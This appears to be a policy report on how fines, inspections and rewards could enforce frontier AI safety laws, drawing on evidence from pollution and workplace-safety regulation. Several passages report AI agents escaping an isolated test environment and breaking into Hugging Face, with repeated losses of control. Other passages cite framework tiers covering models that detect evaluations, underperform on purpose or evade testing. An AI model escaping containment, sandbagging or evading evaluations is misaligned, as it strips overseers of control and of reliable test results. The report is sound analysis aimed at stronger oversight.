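# Fines and Rewards for Frontier AI Safety: What Evidence from Pollution and Workplace Safety Enforcement Shows

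## Fines, rewards and the AI safety rules they would enforce

Governments enforce AI safety rules through inspections, penalties and rewards. The rules discussed here apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Until 2025, these companies were held mainly to their own published promises. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for them, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them under the EU's AI Act.

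These laws are too new for anyone to have measured how companies respond to them. Industrial pollution and workplace safety regulators, however, have inspected and fined companies for more than fifty years, and economists and sociologists have long studied which of their methods had any effect. Whoever designs enforcement for AI will probably draw on that record and will have to judge which parts apply to AI.

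### Why a developer might do too little

Most frontier AI law centres on the safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Following such a policy properly takes time and costs money for staff and computing power. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release. That is long enough for a rival to release a better model first.

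Much of the benefit of safety testing goes to people who don't pay for it. The American state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. Courts might order it to compensate some of them, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and proving that a particular model caused the harm would be hard. A developer that weighs only its own costs and revenues will therefore test less than it would if it had to bear the whole loss. Economists call the loss that falls on outsiders an externality, and their standard example is a factory that dumps waste into a river upstream of a town.

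Developers have their own reasons to be careful. They would lose customers and staff after an accident, and some tested their models extensively before any law required it. The case for enforcement requires only that these private reasons reflect less than the full value of safety to everyone.

An inspector can also measure pollution by putting a meter on a chimney, but nobody has a comparable instrument for the chance that a model will help build a weapon, so the regulator relies heavily on documents that the company writes. Even in these, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must explain the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years. A company could run a weak test, truthfully report that it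 had run a test, and leave the regulator with little means of telling that the test was weak.

### The expected penalty

Most of the economics of enforcement starts from one multiplication. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment times the size of the punishment.

Suppose a developer can save $4 million by skipping a round of tests that its safety framework promises, and that the fine for doing so is $10 million. The regulator examines half of all releases. When it examines one, it notices a skipped round half the time, and it wins a penalty in 80% of those cases. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests, even though the fine is two and a half times what it would save. If the regulator examined every release, the expected penalty would double to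 $4 million. Doubling the fine to $20 million would have the same effect without more inspections.

Multiplying the fine by the chance of punishment leaves out a good deal. Managers act on their own estimate of that chance, which may be far from the true one. A penalized company also faces lawyers' bills, bad press and perhaps a delayed release. And the calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $200 million as equal to a 20% chance of losing $10 million, which few boards of directors would do.

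An inspection or a fine can change the behaviour of the company that receives it, which is called specific deterrence. It can also change the behaviour of companies that only hear about it or expect to be next, which is called general deterrence. Comparing inspected factories with uninspected ones captures only specific deterrence. If the uninspected factories also clean up because their managers have heard about the inspections, the gap between the groups shrinks and enforcement looks less effective than it is. Inspectors also tend to visit places they already suspect, so inspected factories can look worse than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the visit.

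### Deterrence, or cooperation with punishment in reserve

The economist Gary Becker set out the modern theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated offenders as ordinary decision-makers who compare the gain from an offence with the expected punishment, and asked what mix of detection and punishment would cost society least, counting both the harm from offences and the expense of preventing them. Detection is expensive because it requires inspectors, investigators and courts, while a fine costs society little because it mostly moves money from the offender to the treasury. A government on a tight budget should therefore favour large fines and relatively few inspections, at least until the fine exceeds what the offender can pay.

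Deterrence-based enforcement secures compliance by detecting violations and punishing them. Its defenders like it because it is predictable. Every company faces the same penalty for the same breach, and well-connected companies have less room to negotiate their way out. Critics usually object that it assumes companies know when they are breaking the rules. A fine does little to prevent a breach that nobody in the company had noticed, and judges may be reluctant to impose a ruinous penalty for a missing document, even when deterrence would require one that large.

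Ian Ayres, a legal scholar and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist who had studied safety in coal mines, made the best-known case for another approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that companies have mixed motives. Some managers obey a rule because they think it right, others calculate whether obeying serves their interests, and the same manager may do both. Willing managers grow resentful if inspectors treat them as crooks, and then do the legal minimum and stop volunteering information, while calculating managers take advantage of inspectors who trust them.

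Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that the regulator begin with advice and persuasion, and become harsher only if a company fails to fix the problem. Their sequence runs from persuasion through a warning letter, a civil fine and a criminal charge to the suspension and finally the loss of the company's licence. They drew it as a pyramid because the regulator should seldom need the top, though the more general name is an enforcement ladder. When the company corrects itself, the regulator moves back down. Cooperative enforcement in this sense means securing compliance through advice, negotiation and time to correct faults, with punishment held in reserve. The theory depends on the severe penalties at the top, because without them a calculating manager has no reason to listen to a friendly inspector.

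The ladder requires repeated contact, so that the regulator can tell whether a company has responded, and top rungs that officials would really use. It also comes close to forgiving a first offence, which may be acceptable for a leaking pipe but much less so where the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

The two schools disagree largely about why companies break rules, and neither can settle that question from theory. If most violations are choices, Becker's weighing of expected penalties against gains is the right place to start, and a patient regulator mainly gives offenders more time. If most are oversights or honest disagreements about what a vague rule requires, companies learn little from punishment, which may also deprive the regulator of information it needs.

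Rewards fit into both approaches. A subsidy for testing, or a lower fine for a company that reports its own violation, changes Becker's calculation by making good conduct more attractive. Public recognition or less frequent inspection for a company with a good record is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's approach. Legislators can also offer a safe harbour, which legally protects companies that meet a stated condition from some penalty or liability.

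### Why the evidence comes from factories and building sites

In the United States, pollution control and workplace safety regulation took their present form around 1970, when the Environmental Protection Agency was founded and the Occupational Safety and Health Act was passed. Inspectors have since visited enough factories, mills and building sites for researchers to study the effects statistically. Plants that discharge waste into rivers must measure it and report the readings, often every month. Many employers must keep a log of injuries, and workers' compensation claims provide a second record that is harder for employers to manipulate. Researchers can use these records to track a plant before and after an inspection, or to compare similar plants under strict and lenient officials. In a few programmes, officials chose which sites to visit at random, which makes a randomised trial possible.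 Such trials are the most reliable way to tell whether an inspection caused a change.

AI offers almost none of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that three models, from two companies, had passed the size threshold of the American state laws by May 2026. The true number is surely higher, since developers often keep such figures private, but it is tiny compared with the number of factories in a single state. The most important outcome to measure is a catastrophe, which everybody hopes will never happen. River pollution can be measured every month, whereas a developer could neglect safety for years without any visible consequence. The older studies are therefore better evidence of how managers respond to inspectors and fines than of how much a given policy would reduce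 catastrophic risk.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

The EU AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but no one could punish a breach until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers began. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists those powers: the Commission can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines. For models already on sale before August 2025, the full powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

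The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure, according to CSIS's summary. The Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. For example, its signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the new model closely resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified expert. The European Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that most of the relevant companies have signed. Kodama and Chen report that Meta declined. Companies that have not signed must demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way.

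The three American laws share a template. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and they reserve the heaviest duties, and the main fines, for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally
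- report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone

The state attorney general can seek a penalty when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Because the company writes the framework, a company that promises less has less to violate.

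The state laws differ in their details. California allows fifteen days for most incident reports, while New York and Illinois allow seventy-two hours. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this power with California's approach, where changes to the definitions go back to the legislature as recommendations. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. New York's legislators dropped a similar clause, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

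Illinois went furthest in checking compliance. It is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

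Many older summaries of New York's penalties give figures ten times too high. The legislature first set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the reduction to $1 million and $3 million, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, confirm that the governor signed the amended version and that it is final. California's legislators also lowered their maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the enacted figure is $1 million. The EU ceiling in the table comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, the clause of the AI Act on fines for these developers.

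| Law | When it applies | Distinctive duties | Maximum penalty | Reward or leniency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines since 2 August 2026; August 2027 for models on sale before August 2025 | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Signing the Code gives a ready way to show compliance; companies outside it may face more requests for information | European Commission; PPC Land; Kodama and Chen |
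| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for employees who report dangers | $1 million per violation | No penalty for a mistaken statement made reasonably and in good faith | Kodama and Chen; California State Assembly |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Framework in greater detail; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same good-faith exemption; an approved federal rule can replace state incident reporting; no discount for self-reporting | New York State Senate |
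| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit and protection for employees who report dangers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same good-faith exemption; an approved federal standard that includes audits can replace the state's rules; no discount for self-reporting | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |

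The maximum fines differ widely. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% cap is $300 million, while a $1 million cap is 0.01% of revenue. State fines could total more than the table suggests, because the laws cap the fine for each violation and don't specify how many violations a long-running failure counts as. A court may have to decide whether each missed test is a separate violation.

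Most entries in the leniency column spare a company duplicate paperwork or protect an honest mistake, and none pays for extra safety work. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which removes one reason for companies not to report. But a company that finds and reports a breach of its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that hides it. The attorney general could still ask for less than the maximum, because the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

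Some Illinois legislators have considered a much larger reward. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI safety law. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on government testing of AI models before release, but CSIS describes the scheme as voluntary. The same month Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group objecting that the draft does too little about the dangers of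 advanced AI.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a stronger draft discussed by Senate negotiators, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee in charge, told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The Senate draft would override state AI laws as well, so if either proposal passes, the New York and Illinois penalties could lapse before any court has imposed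 one.

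## Define what counts as genuine safety effort

State or federal legislators must decide what to base penalties for frontier developers on before they set the size of the fines or the number of inspectors, because companies tend to supply whatever the regulator measures. If a building firm pays its site managers a bonus for low injury counts, a manager can earn it by repairing the scaffolding or by the less expensive method of persuading workers not to report sprains.

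Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, incentives shift the worker's effort towards those tasks, and stronger incentives shift it further. Sometimes the employer does best with a weak incentive, or none. Frontier developers are in much the same position as the worker. Officials can easily see whether a company has published a safety framework, but can hardly see whether its engineers spent another week trying to make a model misbehave before release. Heavy fines for missing documents could therefore move good people from testing to paperwork.

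Genuine safety effort here means spending, delay or design change that lowers risk, including where no inspector is looking. Symbolic compliance means policies, offices and documents that satisfy a rule on paper without reducing the risk it addresses. A safety framework can be part of either, and the text on the company's website would be the same whether engineers consulted it before every launch or lawyers filed it and forgot it.

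### How vague laws produce visible offices

The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced symbolic compliance to the wording of the law by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, but Congress never clearly defined discrimination, so employers had to work out what compliance looked like. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to track the spread of equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. An employer could point to an office in court far more easily than it could prove that its managers had stopped discriminating.

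Ambiguous terms, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement are features of a law that encourage this response, according to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work. Once one employer's solution survives a legal challenge, others are likely to copy it.

Judges can then make the problem worse. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman et al., 1999) describes how employers came to believe that an internal grievance procedure would protect them from liability, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Some courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of reasonable effort, so employers had in effect helped write the standard that judges applied to them. Other courts disagreed and held employers liable anyway.

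The American state laws on frontier AI have all three features. They define catastrophic risk by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, but mostly leave the developer to decide how to assess it. Most of what they require is writing, publishing and reporting. Their maximum fines are small relative to the size of the developers, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. Edelman's account predicts that developers will respond with frameworks, committees and senior safety titles, and that they will copy whichever of these first satisfies an attorney general.

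Safety committees can still be useful. Equal-opportunity offices gave a budget and a job title to people who cared about discrimination, and some of those people presumably used both to reduce it. A safety committee may do the same for people who care about safety inside an AI company, but a regulator can't infer that it does from the committee's existence alone.

### Ignored policies, ineffective policies and gamed measurements

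A company can have an impressive policy that leaves its risk unchanged for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The most familiar is that nobody follows the policy. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on how organisations respond to outside pressure, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue that scholars have paid too much attention to this case. They think another problem has become more common and matters more, in which staff follow the policy faithfully but it does little for its goal. They expect trouble especially where it is hard to see whether a policy serves its goal. Organisations there build increasingly complicated internal structures, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals. Testing AI models for catastrophic risk fits this description well.

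A company can ignore its own policy without deciding to deceive anyone. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps between policy and practice were intentional and others arose unintentionally. An AI company whose research teams launch experiments faster than its safety staff can review them could easily breach its policy without any executive deciding to do so.

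A single incident can be hard to classify. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, lists isolated environments with restricted outbound connections among the company's security measures.

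The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. If so, OpenAI had safety policies but didn't follow them. OpenAI's own August report, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), said that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. That sounds more like staff followed a policy that wasn't good enough.

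OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state's allegations remain unproven.

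Which account is right matters to a regulator, because a fine for breaking a published promise gives a company a reason to keep the promise but does nothing about a promise that the company kept and that failed to contain the model. The law can have the same defect. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI's framework likewise applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. A developer could carry out every promised check before release and still have an experimental model break into someone else's computers.

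Measurement can also fail when a company arranges to pass the test without changing what happens outside it. Volkswagen equipped diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the Environmental Protection Agency in September 2015. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

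The emissions limit was clear and the pollution controls worked, but Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars' software to recognise the laboratory test, which they could do because the test was predictable. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

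AI developers have simpler ways to game a test, such as choosing the one that makes their model look safest or training the model on questions similar to the evaluator's. But a model can also act like a defeat device without anyone designing it to. OpenAI's framework describes three tiers of loss-of-control risk. Even the lowest tier includes, for example, a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed. A model in the middle tier can reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A developer could test such a model in good faith and still publish results as misleading as Volkswagen's.

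### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The state laws rely on companies to police themselves, so it would help to know when companies that promise to do so follow through. The closest evidence comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), which followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to self-policing. Short and Toffel examined whether compliance practices and outcomes improved afterwards, and gave no credit for the commitment itself.

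Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make good use of a company's own sense of what it ought to do, but cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement.

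The findings on surveillance and threats seem to conflict, but they are consistent if managers have mixed motives, as Ayres and Braithwaite supposed. Routine inspection of a whole industry assures a willing manager that rivals can't easily gain by neglecting safety, and it gives the manager an argument for the safety budget. A threat against one facility may instead lead its managers to make a promise mainly to end the threat. Once the regulator has accepted the promise, the facility has little reason to spend money on keeping it.

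This study was not a randomised trial, and its finding on threats seems somewhat weaker than its finding on surveillance. Facilities that volunteered without being threatened may have had more conscientious managers from the start, in which case withdrawing the threat would not improve other facilities. Inspectors tend to focus on suspect facilities, which should make the closely watched ones look worse, yet these kept their commitments more often.

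The state AI laws more or less reverse the conditions that Short and Toffel found favourable. They use the threat of a fine to make a company write a promise, but give officials few ways to check whether the company keeps it. The comparison isn't exact, because several developers had published safety frameworks before any law required one, which made their promises partly voluntary. The facilities that Short and Toffel studied also had to meet pollution rules that someone else had written, whereas a frontier developer writes many of its own rules.

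### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

California chose this arrangement deliberately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended drawing on the industry's expertise while setting up ways to verify its safety claims independently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, similarly describes a law that relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, which government bodies are supposed to check. Companies have to follow the rules they set, but as Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

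In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The allegations concern the risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model reaches Tier 3 for cyberattacks, for example, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework also has tables of tiers for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It names harmful manipulation as a fourth category but gives no table for it, and calls OpenAI's approach to it exploratory.

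OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini and Nolan, it published no tier for any of these models in any category. It did publish evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that this framework does not cover loss of control, the danger that the July attack had just illustrated.

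OpenAI told Forlini and Nolan that it is "confident" it complies with SB 53, and that it shares its findings through its safety frameworks and the reports it publishes with each model. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI had said much the same about the two frameworks when it published the newer one in May, before the dispute began.

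The framework's wording partly supports each side. The Midas Project can point to OpenAI's commitments to review the risk tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches. Together, these commitments would lead a reader to expect a tier, or at least a section on loss of control. OpenAI can respond that it promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that it never explicitly promised to publish the tier a model had reached.

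If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI must publish a tier for each release, and leaving one out is a violation that anyone can spot. OpenAI's reading would let it comply by assigning tiers privately or by deciding that they were impracticable for a particular model, and outsiders could not tell whether it had done either. This dispute may also cover only one of the relevant duties. SB 53 separately requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, so a court could find a missing assessment unlawful regardless of what the framework says about tiers.

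Neither reading encourages companies to make precise promises. Under the strict reading, a cautious lawyer at a rival company would advise deleting the tables, because a company that never mentions tiers can't break a promise to assign them. Under the lenient reading, a company can keep the tables, but they commit it to very little.

The possible fines give developers a strong reason to promise less. There were three releases, and the framework has tables for three categories. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a court could impose up to $9 million if it treated every missing tier as a separate violation, or up to $3 million if it counted by release. A developer that had promised only to consider relevant risks before each launch would owe nothing for the same conduct.

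An earlier dispute was even more directly about vague wording. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said that interpretation was wrong but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report for the release, it said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came with the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

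Fortune also reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked that ability, and should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. Whoever was right about the model, a company has little reason to write its own rule clearly if it can rely on the rule's ambiguity.

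Elsewhere in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets itself clear deadlines. It will reassess the framework at least every twelve months, publish the reasons for any material change within thirty days, and consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. These deadlines largely follow SB 53 and the EU Code. The wording is vaguer where the law lets the company decide the substance. OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts. It firmly promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable. It also relies partly on what it calls a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold.

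Some of this flexibility is reasonable because testing methods change quickly. A company required to use last year's test might waste weeks on it while a new danger went unexamined. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. The law already limits vagueness by listing subjects that every framework must address, and a blatantly empty document would attract bad press.

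The simplest remedy is for the government to set the questions and let the company choose the methods. Every release report would have to state the level of risk in each category, the evidence for it, who made the decision and what would change it. A developer could still write "not practicable", but would have to explain why publicly. New York's new office could probably require this through its rule-making power, and Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices still open to California. They also warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. A fixed list of categories could leave out the next serious risk, so a yearly review of the list would help.

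Legislators could also instruct courts to interpret ambiguous wording in a safety framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Without that instruction, courts may well favor the company, because judges dislike punishing anyone for breaking an unclear rule.

### Indicators that are harder to fake

Even with better-written promises, the regulator would still be relying on documents. It also needs signs of effort that would be expensive for an indifferent company to produce. Postponing a launch is a stronger sign than appointing a head of safety policy, which costs only one salary. The best indicators also produce evidence the company can't control, such as the emissions measured when Volkswagen's cars were driven on the road.

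Even a good indicator can mislead officials who apply it mechanically. For example, a careful developer may never delay a launch, because it found and fixed the problem months earlier. Raw incident counts are especially misleading. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and Xinhua reports the state's allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27. That gap justifies questions about disclosure. But fining a company for each incident would discourage it from searching its logs thoroughly, because a more thorough search would find more incidents.

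The share of incidents that outsiders noticed first avoids much of this problem, because it falls whenever the company finds an incident first. This measure is also directly relevant to the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The incident reports that state laws already require could supply some of the data.

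Holmström and Milgrom's result is a reason not to attach a large automatic fine or reward to any one of the five indicators in the table, since companies would then concentrate on that number. The indicators will probably work better as a set that officials use to decide where to look more closely.

| Indicator | What to record | How a company could fake it | What makes faking harder |
|---|---|---|---|
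| Release delays caused by test results | Launches that the company postponed, restricted or cancelled, with the test result behind each decision | Set an unrealistically early date, then credit safety testing for a delay that ordinary engineering problems caused | The company files its planned date, and the results that would stop the launch, before testing begins |
| Time taken to fix known faults | Days from the first internal report of a fault to a fix that passes a retest, grouped by severity | Log the fault late, downgrade its severity, or patch only the exact example in the report | Officials take the start date from original messages and logs; someone outside the team retests with new variations |
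| Safety staff and computing budget | Share of total staff time and computing power that goes to finding and reducing severe risks | Relabel ordinary product work as safety, or hire safety staff who have no say over launches | Officials compare a sample of projects with computing logs and ask when safety staff last changed a launch decision |
| Results of unannounced tests | Gap between a model's results on announced and unannounced tests of the same risk | Recognise the tester's account and supply a more cautious version, or train the model on likely questions | Testers use ordinary customer accounts and fresh questions, and look for signs that the model recognises a test |
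| Incidents that outsiders found first | Share of known incidents that a victim, customer or researcher noticed before the developer did | Define "incident" narrowly, backdate the discovery, or pay outsiders to keep quiet | Officials compare the company's dates with victims' records, and the law voids agreements that stop outsiders from reporting |

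## Decide how often to inspect

Officials have to gather evidence like this themselves, so they must decide how many checks to make, where to aim them and how much warning to give. More inspections are the easiest change to budget for, and in the simple expected-penalty calculation, doubling inspections doubles the expected penalty. Field experiments have been less encouraging. Visits from inspectors seem to have made American workplaces safer, but a letter announcing more audits had no measurable effect on Norwegian importers. Indian factories inspected more than twice as often as comparable ones complied only slightly better.

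### What a single visit does

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but weren't inspected. The firms were small, with 34 employees on average. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

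They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order the employer to fill them, so a firm can look more dangerous after an inspection only because it has started recording more of its injuries. AI regulators should expect something similar, because a developer that learns from its first inspection to log incidents properly will probably report more of them the following year.

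The evidence on jobs is more precise than the evidence on sales. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported an estimated 2.7% rise in employment, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, so large job losses are unlikely. For sales, the interval ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so inspections could have reduced these firms' sales considerably without the study detecting it.

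The word "randomized" in the title refers only to the lottery that decided which firms the inspectors would visit. The researchers had no list of the firms that had entered the lottery and lost, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review rates the study's evidence as "moderate", though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the visits.

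*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later studied an inspection lottery that had a record of the workplaces not chosen. Each year, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. Inspectors arrived unannounced, and workplaces didn't know they were on the list until then. Using about 16,000 entries in the lottery between 2001 and 2010, the paper estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

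That agrees closely with the California result, though the agreement may be misleading. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, describes a simpler analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance. That analysis found only 3% fewer serious injuries over four years at the workplaces chosen by lottery, or about 4% fewer at those actually inspected. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7 times in 100.

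The simpler estimate of 4% is probably too low, because OSHA went on to inspect 24% of the losing workplaces within three years, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The published estimate of 9% is meant to correct for this. Even a 4% reduction is worthwhile. It amounts to 0.8 serious injuries prevented by an inspection that cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 of public money per injury, before counting what employers spent on repairs.

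### Where the extra inspections go

OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee, so it matters a great deal which ones they choose. OSHA ranked workplaces by past injuries, but the figures were often out of date by the time an inspector arrived. The 2008 list relied on injuries from 2006. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and calculated that the same number of inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article for The Regulatory Review, they estimated the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

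This was a calculation from past data, and inspectors might find the predictions harder to use in practice. But choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as choosing those where a visit would prevent the most. A regulator still needs a good estimate of where the danger is now, but it may not need to predict which companies will respond best to an inspection. This matters for AI because nobody has the data to make that prediction.

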